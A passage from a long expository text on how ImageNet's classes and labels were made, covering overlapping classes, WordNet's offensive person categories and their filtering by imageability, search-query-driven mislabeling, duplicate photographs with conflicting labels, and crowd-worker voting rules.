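Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relied more on the photographs than the definitions, and merged classes more freely. They treated "bathtub" and "tub" as interchangeable, and also "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", because most of the pictures under "Eskimo dog" show huskies. They also merged classes whose names are not synonyms. They merged "printer" with "photocopier" because many machines now do both jobs, and "breastplate" with "cuirass" because the two pieces of armour look the same from the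 front, which is how most of the photographs show them. These merges make sense for scoring the existing photographs, but the armour classes would not need to be merged for a new set that showed the armour from behind.

Another option is to drop one of the two classes. This works well for parts and wholes, since without "space bar", a picture of a keyboard has one fewer possible label. The organisers had already dropped classes in 2011 to suit the box-drawing task. But a space bar is a reasonable thing for a model to recognise, and where objects merely appear together, too many classes would be lost. To keep other labels from also fitting pictures of a "desktop computer", the designer would have to drop monitors, keyboards and desks.

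A designer who wants to keep all the classes can let a photograph have several labels. The annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* did this, with a different rule for each kind of overlap:

| Kind of overlap | Example | What the annotators did |
|---|---|---|
| One class inside another | agaric, mushroom | chose the narrower class; the broader one followed automatically |
| Part and whole | space bar, keyboard | labeled both |
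| Near-synonyms | laptop, notebook | chose one of the two and stuck to it |
| Classes that cut across each other | cardigan, wool | gave the same object both labels |

The team gave more than one label to 33.3% of the validation photographs. Using several labels describes the pictures better than any single label could, and nobody has to decide which object matters most. But it takes a lot of work, because someone has to check every picture for 1,000 kinds of object. The team first asked its annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person searched for objects a few dozen pixels wide. It then asked them to label only the objects that stand out at first sight.

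The contest's organisers tried broader classes themselves. In 2013 they added a detection task, in which programs had to find every object from any of 200 classes and draw a box around each. To make the list, Russakovsky and colleagues started from the 1,000 classes and removed those that filled more than half the picture on average, such as "T-shirt" and "manhole cover", and others that seemed unsuitable, such as "hay" and "barbershop". They merged the remaining 494 into mostly basic-level classes, so that all the species of bird became "bird". They wanted classes that people could easily identify and label. They also narrowed PASCAL VOC's "potted plant" to "flower pot", because it had been one of the hardest classes to label consistently.

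As with the 1,000 classes, none of the 200 is an ancestor of another. Broader classes remove many of the overlaps between neighbouring species and breeds, but a photograph can still contain both a dog and a chair. This does no harm in the detection task, because each object has its own box and name, but it would still be a problem in a contest with one label per photograph.

Basic-level classes also leave fine distinctions untested. A model that labels every dog "dog" may or may not be able to distinguish a whippet from an Italian greyhound, and no score on the 200 classes would show whether it can. The organisers answered that a second program could sort the dogs into breeds afterwards, but building and testing that program would require photographs labeled by breed. This is the best argument for the 90 dog breeds of 2012. A list that stopped at "dog" and "bird" would also have become too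 easy much sooner. Fine distinctions are worth testing if they are real and the people who check the labels can see them, but ImageNet's workers had no training in dog breeds.

All of these remedies start from WordNet's entries and repair the list afterwards. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, propose building the tree from visible features instead. They worked with nine categories of musical instrument and 3,660 images. Taut strings make something a stringed instrument, and the number of strings divides the group further, so six-string and thirteen-string instruments go in different classes. They assign labels only after settling the visual classes. The method leaves parts such as car wheels for later work, and it would group together many things that people call by different names. But it would have separated laptops from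 notebooks only if someone could point to a visible difference between them.

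## Word senses that no photograph can show, and the categories for people

WordNet has a synset for two-year-old horses, a category used in racing. It is easy to define, but a photograph of a two-year-old looks much like one of a three-year-old. Deng and colleagues gave it as an example of a synset that is hard to illustrate because of its definition. In 2009, about 20% of ImageNet's synsets held very few photographs. In some cases, the web had few pictures of the subject. It had few of the vespertilian bat, for instance, though a zoologist could presumably recognise one.

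For some synsets, no photograph won a majority of workers' votes. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that the synset was hard to illustrate with pictures. The search might also have missed suitable pictures, but they thought that was rare.

This safeguard depends on workers saying no when they can't tell. A worker who sees a young horse next to the words "two-year-old horse" has no evidence against the label and may well accept it. The synset then fills with photographs whose label nobody could have checked, which is worse than an empty synset. The branches the team had finished by 2009 did not include people, and adding them brought in many more nouns whose meaning a photograph can't show.

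### WordNet's words for people

The full ImageNet had 2,832 synsets under "person", with about 1.18 million photographs, or 8.3% of the collection. WordNet covers the English nouns that describe people by their jobs, relatives, religions, debts and failings. Its hierarchy lists "loser" as a kind of person in the same way that it lists "whippet" as a kind of dog.

In their September 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described ImageNet's categories for people. They reported that "gal" had the most photographs, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". A portrait doesn't show whether an old man has grandchildren. Other categories included "debtor", "snob", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac", as well as many racist and misogynistic terms. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, although a photograph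 doesn't show a professor's rank.

Some of the photographs Crawford and Paglen found had these labels:

| What the photograph shows | Label |
|---|---|
| A child wearing sunglasses | failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person |
| A pregnant woman asleep in an airplane seat | snob |
| A man eating a sandwich | selfish person |

WordNet's sense of "snob" is perfectly clear, so the trouble here isn't ambiguity. The photograph just contains no evidence either way.

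To show what a program learns from such labels, Crawford and Paglen put a classifier called ImageNet Roulette online. It was trained only on the person categories, excluding proper nouns. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces and the classifier chose a label for each. The site then returned the picture with each face boxed and labeled. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project "a provocation".

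A classifier like this always outputs a label from its list, so it labels a stranger "snob" whenever that label scores highest. ImageNet Roulette therefore showed what a model can learn from the labels, but not that any product was treating people this way. Princeton University said in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* that researchers had rarely used the person categories. That may be true of research on recognising people, but many general-purpose models were trained on them. Of the 65 models surveyed by Luccioni and Crawford, 62 were trained on versions of ImageNet that still contained the whole person branch. Developers usually retrain such models on another list of classes before using them, so the insults rarely appear in the output.

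### The argument about reading people from pictures

Labeling photographs "debtor" makes sense only if debtors share something a camera can record. Crawford and Paglen compare this assumption to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also argue that no collection of labeled images can be neutral, so deleting offensive words or balancing the groups of people shown will not fix the problem.

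The comparison with physiognomy is hard to rebut for labels like "debtor" or "kleptomaniac". The broader argument is less useful to a designer who has to distinguish such labels from ones like "apple", because it applies to both, even though Crawford and Paglen concede that "apple" might seem "reasonably uncontroversial".

The essay's most detailed critic was Michael Lyons, whose own photographs it used as an example. In 1996, Lyons and two colleagues planned JAFFE, a set of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines label emotions, and that it was based on the assumption of a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true feelings. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons replied that the team had made JAFFE to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, and that its labels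 recorded the poses the women were asked to make. He also objected that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited the photographs without the women's consent, and had lumped laboratory photographs together with pictures taken from the web. In a second reply, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he went through the essay's statements about JAFFE one by one and called them a straw man.

Lyons makes a good case about JAFFE, but it doesn't justify ImageNet's labels for people. Lyons sympathised with the essay's aims and called some of those labels "bizarre and demeaning".

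JAFFE's ratings also suggest a more careful way to label people. Sixty observers rated each picture from 1 to 5 on six emotion words, and the dataset gives their averages. Fear was the highest-rated word for only 25% of the fear poses. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one anger pose as anger. A JAFFE rating describes what a particular group of viewers saw, so it can be accurate even if the woman felt nothing. The label "snob" describes the person in the photograph, so agreement among viewers doesn't make it correct.

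### How the ImageNet team filtered the branch

The ImageNet team had started its own review before the essay came out. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a post dated 17 September 2019, two days before the essay's date, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) said that they had begun in September 2018 and had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. They stressed that the work was entirely their own. The two groups had at least been in touch, since the essay's acknowledgements thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team.

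The full paper, by Yang and colleagues, traces the problems to three causes. WordNet's vocabulary dated from the last century and had stagnated. ImageNet had tried to illustrate every synset, even those that a photograph can't show. The photographs within a category showed some groups of people far more often than others.

In 2009 the team had already removed every synset whose gloss contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but some offensive synsets carried no warning. This time twelve graduate students read the names and glosses of the person synsets and marked each one offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. The "sensitive" label covered words that could hurt if misapplied, including words for nationality, religion and sexual orientation, and unflattering words such as "thief".

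The students had to judge each sense of a word separately. "Lightweight" was unsafe when it meant a person of little significance and safe when it meant a wrestler. Their instructions were to mark a synset unsafe if in doubt, and to ignore whether a photograph could show it. They marked 1,593 synsets as offensive or sensitive, more than half the branch. Twelve students from one department are a small panel for judging offence, and Yang and colleagues acknowledged that such judgments are subjective and change over time.

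For the remaining 1,239 synsets, Yang and colleagues measured imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Online workers read each synset's words and gloss and rated how easily they could picture it, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To check the workers, Yang and colleagues included twenty synsets with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "irreligionist" (1). They discarded all ratings from anyone whose root-mean-square error on these was 2 or more, which excludes a worker who answers 3 every time.

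The number of ratings depended on how much people agreed. Once a synset had at least four, Yang and colleagues compared the latest three with all the earlier ones. They stopped if each new rating *x* satisfied

μ − σ ≤ *x* ≤ μ + σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier ratings. Otherwise they asked another worker. Four identical ratings were enough to settle a synset, but the average was 8.8. The final score was the mean of all the ratings.

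The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues drew the line at 4, which excluded "bookworm" (3.77) and kept "cashier" (4.20). The two filters together left about a ninth of the photographs:

| Part of the person branch | Synsets | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, imageability 4 or above | 158 | 133,697 |
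| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

To study representation, the researchers took the 139 remaining synsets that had at least 100 photographs and had workers mark the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 photographs from each. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a synset's photographs showed someone with dark skin, but the figure was 66.4% for "rapper" and 51.9% for "first lady", the latter because most of those photographs showed Michelle Obama.

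Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these annotations because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person in the photograph. They proposed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving out some photographs of the larger groups. It could have balanced gender in 131 synsets, skin colour in 117 and adult age groups in 81. Balancing would not help with categories defined by traits that a photograph can't show.

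In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan to remove photographs as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

The ImageNet team released the filtered collection in March 2021. The paper had proposed deleting the unsafe synsets and warning people against training on the ones with low imageability, but the release dropped both groups. The announcement gave the number of filtered synsets as 2,702, but Luccioni and Crawford's class counts show a drop of 2,674, which matches the paper. They also found 25,593 photographs from removed categories still in the collection, because they also belonged to other synsets. Some pictures from "cover girl", for example, remained under "G-string".

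### What an imageability score measures

"Daughter" received a perfect score of 5.0, although every woman and girl is a daughter. "Sister" scored 4.6 and "mother" 4.3. Yang and colleagues suggested that raters had pictured their own daughters or sisters. The raters answered the question correctly, but imagining a daughter doesn't help anyone identify one in a photograph.

Words that few people know can also score too low. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues saw some benefit in these low scores, because workers are more likely to mislabel things whose names they don't know.

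Luccioni and Crawford found "friend" and "stranger" among the 158 categories that remained. Both words describe a relationship, so the same person can be either to different people. "Assistant professor", one of Crawford and Paglen's examples, also remained alongside "professor", although the filter was supposed to remove it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether imageable categories are easier for a program to learn. They trained a standard neural network on 143 safe synsets, with 700 photographs of each, and tested it on 200 more of each. Its accuracy was 63.8% on synsets that scored 4 or above and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability explained only about 5% of the variation. Four of the synsets show why the relationship is so weak:

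| Synset | Imageability | Accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The photographs look alike |
| bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | WordNet has two synsets for "bridegroom" |
| ancient | 2.5 | 89% | Many photographs show ancient objects, not people |
| conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | Groups of people talking look too varied |

One "bridegroom" synset means a man who has recently married, and the other means a man taking part in his own wedding. Neither is an ancestor of the other, so the pair satisfies the rule against overlap, but most men at their own wedding soon belong to both. The network did well on "ancient", a category for people, partly by recognising pottery and similar objects, so a high score doesn't prove that a label describes something visible about a person.

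Filtering by imageability therefore only partly answers Crawford and Paglen's objection. It removed "policyholder", "epileptic" and "monolingual", which no photograph can reliably show, but kept "daughter" because the workers rated words without seeing any photographs. A closer test would be to show people photographs of women with and without siblings and count how often they picked out the sisters. They would presumably do little better than chance, but would easily pick out skiers in a similar test. Yang and colleagues agreed that ease of recognition from visual cues would suit an image collection better, but they chose imageability because psychologists already had a well-tested way to measure it.

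A label can be bad even if the trait it names is visible. Yang and colleagues wrote that calling a label "safe" meant only that the word itself was not offensive, and that each use of such labels needed its own ethical justification. They gave spotting swimmers to protect them as an example of a use that might be justified. Luccioni and Crawford object to assigning identities from pictures at all, and ask why someone hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman".

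The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Yang and colleagues wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". A photograph can show that someone is playing basketball, but not whether they play at other times. Labeling activities instead would answer much of the objection, but it would mean giving up WordNet's nouns for people.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

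TinyImages, the earlier collection that Deng and colleagues had criticised for its noisy labels, had the same problem with its categories for people. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman's *80 million tiny images* describes 79,302,017 pictures, each 32 pixels square and "loosely labeled" with one of 75,062 WordNet nouns. The collection used only non-abstract nouns, but that rule doesn't exclude insults such as "loser", which count as non-abstract because they refer to people.

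Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported in *Large image datasets* that some of the categories were slurs, with photographs of people filed under them. The creators soon withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. They blamed an automated procedure that "relied on nouns from WordNet", in a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020). They added that the collection was too large, and the pictures too small, for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive image.

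Insults got into both ImageNet and Tiny Images through their lists of nouns. The workers who checked ImageNet did not keep the insults out, because they judged whether a photograph fitted a category, not whether the category should exist. The list of nouns is easier to fix than the pictures, since a dozen people can read 2,832 glosses. Deleting the worst nouns from Tiny Images would still have left offensive pictures under harmless nouns, and people often can't make out what a picture that small shows.

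Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance the "WordNet effect". They found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe synsets in another collection, Tencent ML-Images, including "bad person" and "orphan". (They describe the 1,593 as non-imageable, but the students had marked them as unsafe without considering imageability.)

### People in ImageNet-1k

The filtering did not change ImageNet-1k. Crawford and Paglen wrote that the contest's classes left out the person category, which is almost right, since only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people. Yang and colleagues rated all three safe, with imageability scores of 5.0 for "scuba diver" and "bridegroom" and 4.6 for "ballplayer". "Bridegroom" here means a man at his own wedding, which a photograph can usually show. The three classes have 150 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so misclassifying all of them would lower a model's top-1 accuracy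 by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Many more people appear in photographs labeled as something else. Luccioni and Crawford report that 17% of the photographs in ImageNet-1k contain at least one face. The ImageNet team has published a version with the faces blurred, and models lose very little accuracy on it.

Distinctions that a photograph can't show affect ImageNet-1k mainly in its object classes, such as "missile" and "projectile". Yang and colleagues rated only words for people, so their scores don't cover the 997 classes that don't describe people.

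## Finding photographs by searching for the words

After choosing a synset, the ImageNet team needed several hundred photographs of it, which it found by typing the synset's words into image search engines. WordNet gave each synset a specific sense, but the search engines received only the words, so the sense had little influence on which pictures they returned.

### From a synset to 10,000 candidates

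For each synset, Deng and colleagues sent its synonyms to several search engines. Russakovsky and colleagues name the photo-sharing site Flickr as one of the sources. Tiny Images had estimated that only about 10% of image search results were correct, so the team needed 5,000 to 10,000 images to end up with 500 to 1,000 photographs of a synset. An engine usually returned far fewer per query, at most a few hundred to a thousand.

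So the team added more queries. If a word from one of the synset's parents, its nearest ancestors in the tree, also appeared in the synset's gloss, the team added that word to the query. The gloss for "whippet" is "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the wordnets for those languages.

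Expanding and translating the queries was meant to find more pictures, and more varied ones, but it also helps a little with ambiguity. A search for "whippet" may return the First World War tank of that name, while "whippet dog" shouldn't. Translating through a wordnet preserves the sense, so the river bank becomes "orilla" in Spanish and the financial bank becomes "banco". But the search engine also treats the Spanish word as a string, and "banco" can mean a bench too. The team also kept the results of the plain English queries, so any pictures of tanks went into the same pool as the dogs.

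Last, the team removed duplicate images within each synset's pool, which left an average of more than 10,000 candidates per synset. That makes over 52 million candidates for the 5,247 synsets in the 2009 collection. The collection had 3.2 million photographs, so about 6% of the candidates passed the workers' checks.

Every candidate photograph had a proposed label before anyone had looked at it. Workers could reject that label but not replace it, so a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse on it was labelled "desk", "monitor" or "mouse" depending on which search had found it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* concludes that the search query, rather than any property of the image, typically determines which of several possible labels a photograph has. Beyer and colleagues had made much the same point in 2020. Deng and colleagues wrote that ImageNet avoids ambiguous words "by construction",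 which is true of what the labels mean, but whether the photographs fit that meaning depends on the word. "Tennis ball" causes few problems, but some other classes ended up with the wrong photographs.

### When the word finds something else

WordNet defines "sunglass" as "a convex lens that focuses the rays of the sun", used to start fires, and has a separate synset for "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades". Both are classes in ImageNet-1k, but Kisel and colleagues found that the photographs in both show sunglasses. The search engines presumably treated "sunglass" as the singular of "sunglasses", as most people would. The rule about parent words may have made this worse. The definition of "sunglass" contains "lens", and if a parent synset did too, the team would have searched for "sunglass lens", which normally means part of a pair of sunglasses.

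The classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" overlap, as "laptop" and "notebook" do, but for a different reason. The definitions of "laptop" and "notebook" overlap, whereas those of "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are far apart and only their photographs are alike. A model can't do much better than guess which of the two labels a pair of sunglasses has. The two classes have 100 validation photographs between them, so guessing lowers a model's top-1 accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

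A collector could catch this fault by comparing the results of the two searches. If "sunglass" and "sunglasses" return many of the same pictures, the engine isn't separating the senses, and the collector can try another name, such as "burning glass", or drop the class. The ImageNet team looked for duplicates only within a synset, so its check could not have revealed this overlap.

Sometimes only one word in a synset brings in the wrong photographs. The synset for the black-footed ferret, a wild animal, contains the names "black-footed ferret", "ferret" and "Mustela nigripes". "Ferret" alone usually means the pet. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues checked the 50 validation photographs and found one black-footed ferret and about 40 domestic ferrets. Searching only for the other two names would have kept out most of the pets but produced far fewer candidates, and there may not be many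 hundreds of good photographs of the wild animal.

The category "diaper, nappy, napkin" has a similar weakness, since a search for "napkin" mostly finds table napkins. Workers can easily reject those, but rejecting a pet ferret takes some knowledge. Ambiguous words probably cause the most errors when the wrong thing looks like the right one.

"Tiger cat" is an exception because some of its wrong photographs are easy to spot. WordNet has two synsets with this name. ImageNet-1k uses the one for a striped cat. The other, "tiger cat, Felis tigrina", is a medium-sized wildcat of Central and South America. Kisel and colleagues found striped domestic cats in the class, along with cats whose coats are hard to see, small wild cats that may be ocelots, margays or oncillas, and many tigers. The small wild cats belong to the wildcat sense. The tigers fit neither sense and have their own class, but their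 captions would naturally contain the word "tiger". The rule about parent words could not have helped much, because the only animal word in the gloss is "cat", which was already in the query.

To estimate the mixture, Kisel and colleagues ran the vision-language model OpenCLIP on the training photographs of three classes:

| Original label | OpenCLIP chose "tiger" | OpenCLIP chose "tabby" | OpenCLIP chose "tiger cat" | OpenCLIP chose another class |
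|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| tabby | 0% | 76.4% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| tiger | 99.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% |

The 23.8% is probably close to the true share of tigers, since OpenCLIP recognised nearly all the photographs labeled "tiger" and never mistook a tabby for a tiger. Each ImageNet-1k class has between 732 and 1,300 training photographs, so about 170 to 310 photographs of tigers are labeled as house cats.

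The 57.2% is harder to interpret because people ordinarily call a striped domestic cat a tabby, so OpenCLIP may have been right about most of these photographs even though its answer didn't match the label. The table can't show how many wild cats there are, because ImageNet-1k has no class for them and OpenCLIP had to assign them to other classes.

A collector today could run a model like OpenCLIP over the candidates and set aside any that it confidently assigns to another class. This would remove the tigers with little effort, but it would help much less with the tabbies, where the problem is the two definitions, and not at all with a species that isn't on the list. No such model existed in 2009, but someone who looked through the first few pages of results for "tiger cat" would surely have noticed the tigers.

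The class "ear, spike, capitulum" is a milder case. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the class nominally means spikes of grain, but the overwhelming majority of its photographs show corn (maize). Open English Wordnet defines the synset as "fruiting spike of a cereal plant especially corn", so an ear of corn is a good example, and the paper is too harsh in calling this an obvious discrepancy. Still, the class has become narrower than its definition, which also covers ears of wheat and barley.

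"Ear", "spike" and "capitulum" are all poor search terms for a cereal. "Ear" mostly finds the body part, "spike" could find nearly anything with a point, and "capitulum" has two other senses in Open English Wordnet, one of which covers a head of cauliflower. Workers could easily have rejected most of those results. That left ears of corn, perhaps the only cereal ears that English speakers regularly photograph and call ears. Many of these pictures have two correct labels, because ImageNet-1k also has a class called "corn".

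A collector could get a wider range by searching separately for ears of wheat, barley and corn and taking a set number of each. Searching for narrower kinds without setting numbers can also produce an odd mixture. CIFAR-10, for example, is a ten-class collection whose makers selected pictures from Tiny Images by keyword. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) traced each CIFAR-10 photograph back to its keyword and found that the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber".

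### Running the same searches again

The contest's training photographs came from ImageNet, but it needed validation and test photographs that were not already there. Its organisers therefore repeated the collection procedure for the 1,000 classes and divided the new photographs at random between the two sets. Kisel and colleagues report that this second collection took place up to three years after the first. The random division should make the validation and test sets similar to each other, but it doesn't make either one resemble the training set.

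The training photographs for "canoe" mainly show canoes, with many kayaks and some other boats, but all 50 validation photographs show kayaks. The two don't look much alike in use. People usually kneel in a canoe and use a short paddle with one blade, while kayakers sit and use a long paddle with a blade at each end.

The validation labels are still correct by WordNet's definitions. WordNet describes a *canoe* as a "small and light boat; pointed at both ends; propelled with a paddle", and lists the kayak as a kind of canoe. The *kayak.n.01* page of BEHAVIOR, a Stanford project that also uses WordNet's synsets, likewise gives "canoe" as the kayak's parent. It defines a kayak as having "a light frame made watertight with animal skins", so a modern plastic kayak arguably fits the entry for "canoe" better than its own.

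A model's accuracy on "canoe" does not show whether it can recognise an open canoe, and a vision-language model scores far higher when the class is named "kayak". Checking each label against WordNet would not reveal the problem, because every label passes. A collector would have to compare the two sets of photographs side by side.

Kisel and colleagues don't explain why the second search found only kayaks. The first search may have used up many of the best canoe pictures, since no validation photograph has an identical copy under the same label in the training set. But that can hardly explain why the second search found no canoes at all. The search engines' rankings may also have changed between the two searches.

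"Planetarium" had a different problem. Of its 50 validation photographs, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training set also has many photographs of this building, but it includes a much wider range of other planetariums. The Spanish queries may have contributed, and a striking building probably attracts more photographers. All 34 labels are correct, and a check for duplicates would not remove the pictures, because they are different photographs. But a model that recognised only this building would score 68% on the class. Limiting the number of photographs from any one place would prevent this if the collector knows where they were taken, but if not, somebody has to look at all 50 together.

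Recht and colleagues later tried to reproduce the validation set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, all uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, and gave workers the same kind of task. They wrote that the original mix of images was "astonishingly hard to replicate". Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

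That drop may have come more from how Recht and colleagues chose among the search results than from the searches themselves, since they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates. Still, the experiment shows that following the same written procedure doesn't guarantee an equivalent set of photographs.

The simplest way to avoid drift between training and validation is to collect all the photographs once, then divide them at random. Both sets would then contain canoes and kayaks in similar proportions. But a random division can put photographs from the same session in both sets. Vasudevan and colleagues found a validation picture of two dogs playing whose ten closest matches in the training set all showed the same two dogs. A careful collector would therefore keep all the photographs from a session in the same set.

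### One photograph under two labels

While looking for duplicates across ImageNet-1k, Kisel and colleagues found a picture labeled "computer mouse" in the validation set and a slightly altered copy labeled "mousetrap" in the training set. Most of the copies they and others have found are identical in every pixel.

Vasudevan and colleagues counted 797 validation photographs, or 1.6% of the set, that also occur in the training set. They were the first to notice that every one of them has a different label there. This fits the procedure Deng and colleagues described. The team removed duplicates within a synset, so a photograph could not appear twice under "Australian terrier", but nothing stopped a second search from bringing it back under another breed. Kisel and colleagues found more copies inside each set:

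| Where the identical copies are | Number found | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One in validation, one or more in training | 797 validation photographs | always different |
| Both in validation | 29 pairs | always different |
| All in training | 5,836 photographs | different for 5,724 of them |
| Both in the final test set | 89 pairs | secret |

Photographs that appear twice, under different classes, are the clearest evidence that the search query determined the label. The two copies have the same content, so the content can't explain why their labels differ. A different search found each copy, and each time workers accepted the label that came with the search.

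Both labels can be right. Vasudevan and colleagues could check 331 of the training copies against lists of every label experts had accepted for the matching validation photographs. The training label was on the list for 219 of them (66%), and the experts considered it wrong for the rest. Many of the copies show things that are easy to confuse, such as similar breeds of dog, and at most one of the labels can be right in those cases.

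The copies also give an idea of how predictable a label is from the picture alone. ResNet-50, a standard neural network, had a top-1 accuracy of 76.0% on the whole validation set but only 26.9% on the 797 photographs. Its training set included those exact pictures with different labels, which it had partly learned. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training set and retrained the network, its accuracy on the 797 rose to 40.2%. Kisel and colleagues' figures for OpenCLIP, which never trained on ImageNet's labels, imply an accuracy of about 44% on the same photographs.

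Models that haven't seen the other label match the original one a little less than half the time, about as often as if they chose between the two labels at random. This result can't be generalised to the rest of the validation set, because a photograph that turns up in two searches, and that workers accept both times, is more ambiguous than most.

Duplicates between training and test data normally inflate a model's accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 test photographs in CIFAR-10, 8% of the total, had near-copies in the training set, and most models labeled 99 to 100% of them correctly. In ImageNet-1k, exact copies have the opposite effect because their labels differ. When Kisel and colleagues left out every validation photograph with an exact copy in the training or validation set, accuracy rose from 84.61% to 85.32% for OpenCLIP and from 85.56% to 86.57% for EfficientNetV2,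 a model trained on ImageNet. Near-copies, such as cropped versions or two views of the same dam, mostly have matching labels, and removing them changed the scores by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

Exact copies can be found by comparing the images across all the classes, which was possible in 2009. To find near-copies, Kisel and colleagues used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, looked up the five images with the closest numbers, and checked the likely matches by eye. If the same photograph appears under two classes, workers have accepted both labels for it, so it needs either both labels or a check by someone who can see both names, rather than the deletion of one copy at random.

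In 2013 the contest's organisers added a detection task with 200 broader classes. About 23% of its validation and test images came from Flickr searches for scenes, such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo", or for pairs of objects, such as "tiger lion". Annotators then recorded which of the 200 classes each picture contained, so a photograph that came up for "tiger lion" didn't have to be labelled as either animal. Even with 200 classes, the organisers could not afford to ask about every class for every picture, so they designed broader questions that ruled out many classes at once.

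## Asking workers to confirm a label

Most of the photographs that the searches returned did not match the category searched for. To sort them, Deng and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay.

A worker saw a batch of candidate photographs for one synset, along with its definition and a link to a Wikipedia article, and judged whether each photograph contained an object of that kind. Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures, so they encouraged workers to accept photographs that were cluttered, showed several objects, or partly hid the object.

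Tsipras and colleagues rebuilt the task in 2020. On their sample page, workers saw 48 photographs and had to tick each one that contained at least one "Lhasa or Lhasa apso", a long-haired dog from Tibet. The instructions were to ignore other objects, clutter and text, and to skip drawings and paintings.

The page mentions only one breed, though ImageNet-1k also includes the Shih-Tzu, the Tibetan terrier and other small dogs with long coats. A worker who doesn't know this has no reason to look for the details that distinguish the breeds, and no way to answer "this is a Shih-Tzu". Tsipras and colleagues call the question "somewhat leading", since workers are likely to say yes to anything that looks about right.

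### How many votes a photograph needed

Workers often disagreed. Deng and colleagues printed six workers' answers about whether three photographs showed a Burmese cat. All six accepted one photograph, four accepted another and three accepted the third.

A photograph therefore needed what the team called a "convincing majority", and the size of that majority depended on the synset. For each synset, the team drew a random sample of the candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each. From these votes it calculated how likely a photograph was to be good after a given number of yes and no votes. For the rest of the candidates, it collected votes until this probability reached a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues gave these figures for two synsets:

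| Yes votes | No votes | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Deng and colleagues don't state their threshold, but suppose it was 0.95. A photograph of a cat would then be accepted after two yes votes, which give 0.97. For "Burmese cat", two yes votes give only 0.83 and three give 0.90, so the team would have to ask a fourth worker. The third vote raised the odds from about 5 to 1 to 9 to 1. If each further yes vote raised them by the same factor, four would give 0.94 and five would give 0.97. That fits Deng and colleagues' remark that a Burmese cat might need five workers.

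A yes vote and a no vote roughly cancel out. Two yes votes and one no give a photograph about the same confidence as a single yes, 0.85 for "cat" and 0.68 for "Burmese cat". Confidence therefore depends on how far yes votes outnumber no votes, and a harder synset needs a bigger lead to reach the same level.

The rule saved a lot of work. Collecting ten votes on each of the roughly 52 million candidate images in 2009 would have required more than 500 million answers, and it doesn't take ten people to confirm that an image shows a cat.

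The rule's weakness is its definition of a good photograph. Deng and colleagues describe no source for the right answers in the sample except the workers' own votes. If they used no other source, the 0.90 for "Burmese cat" is the chance that a larger group of workers would accept the photograph, rather than the chance that the cat is Burmese.

More votes correct careless slips, because different workers rarely make the same slip on the same photograph, but not mistakes that most workers share. For example, if 80% of workers would accept a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret, a majority of five would accept the wrong label 94% of the time.

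### The 99.7% figure

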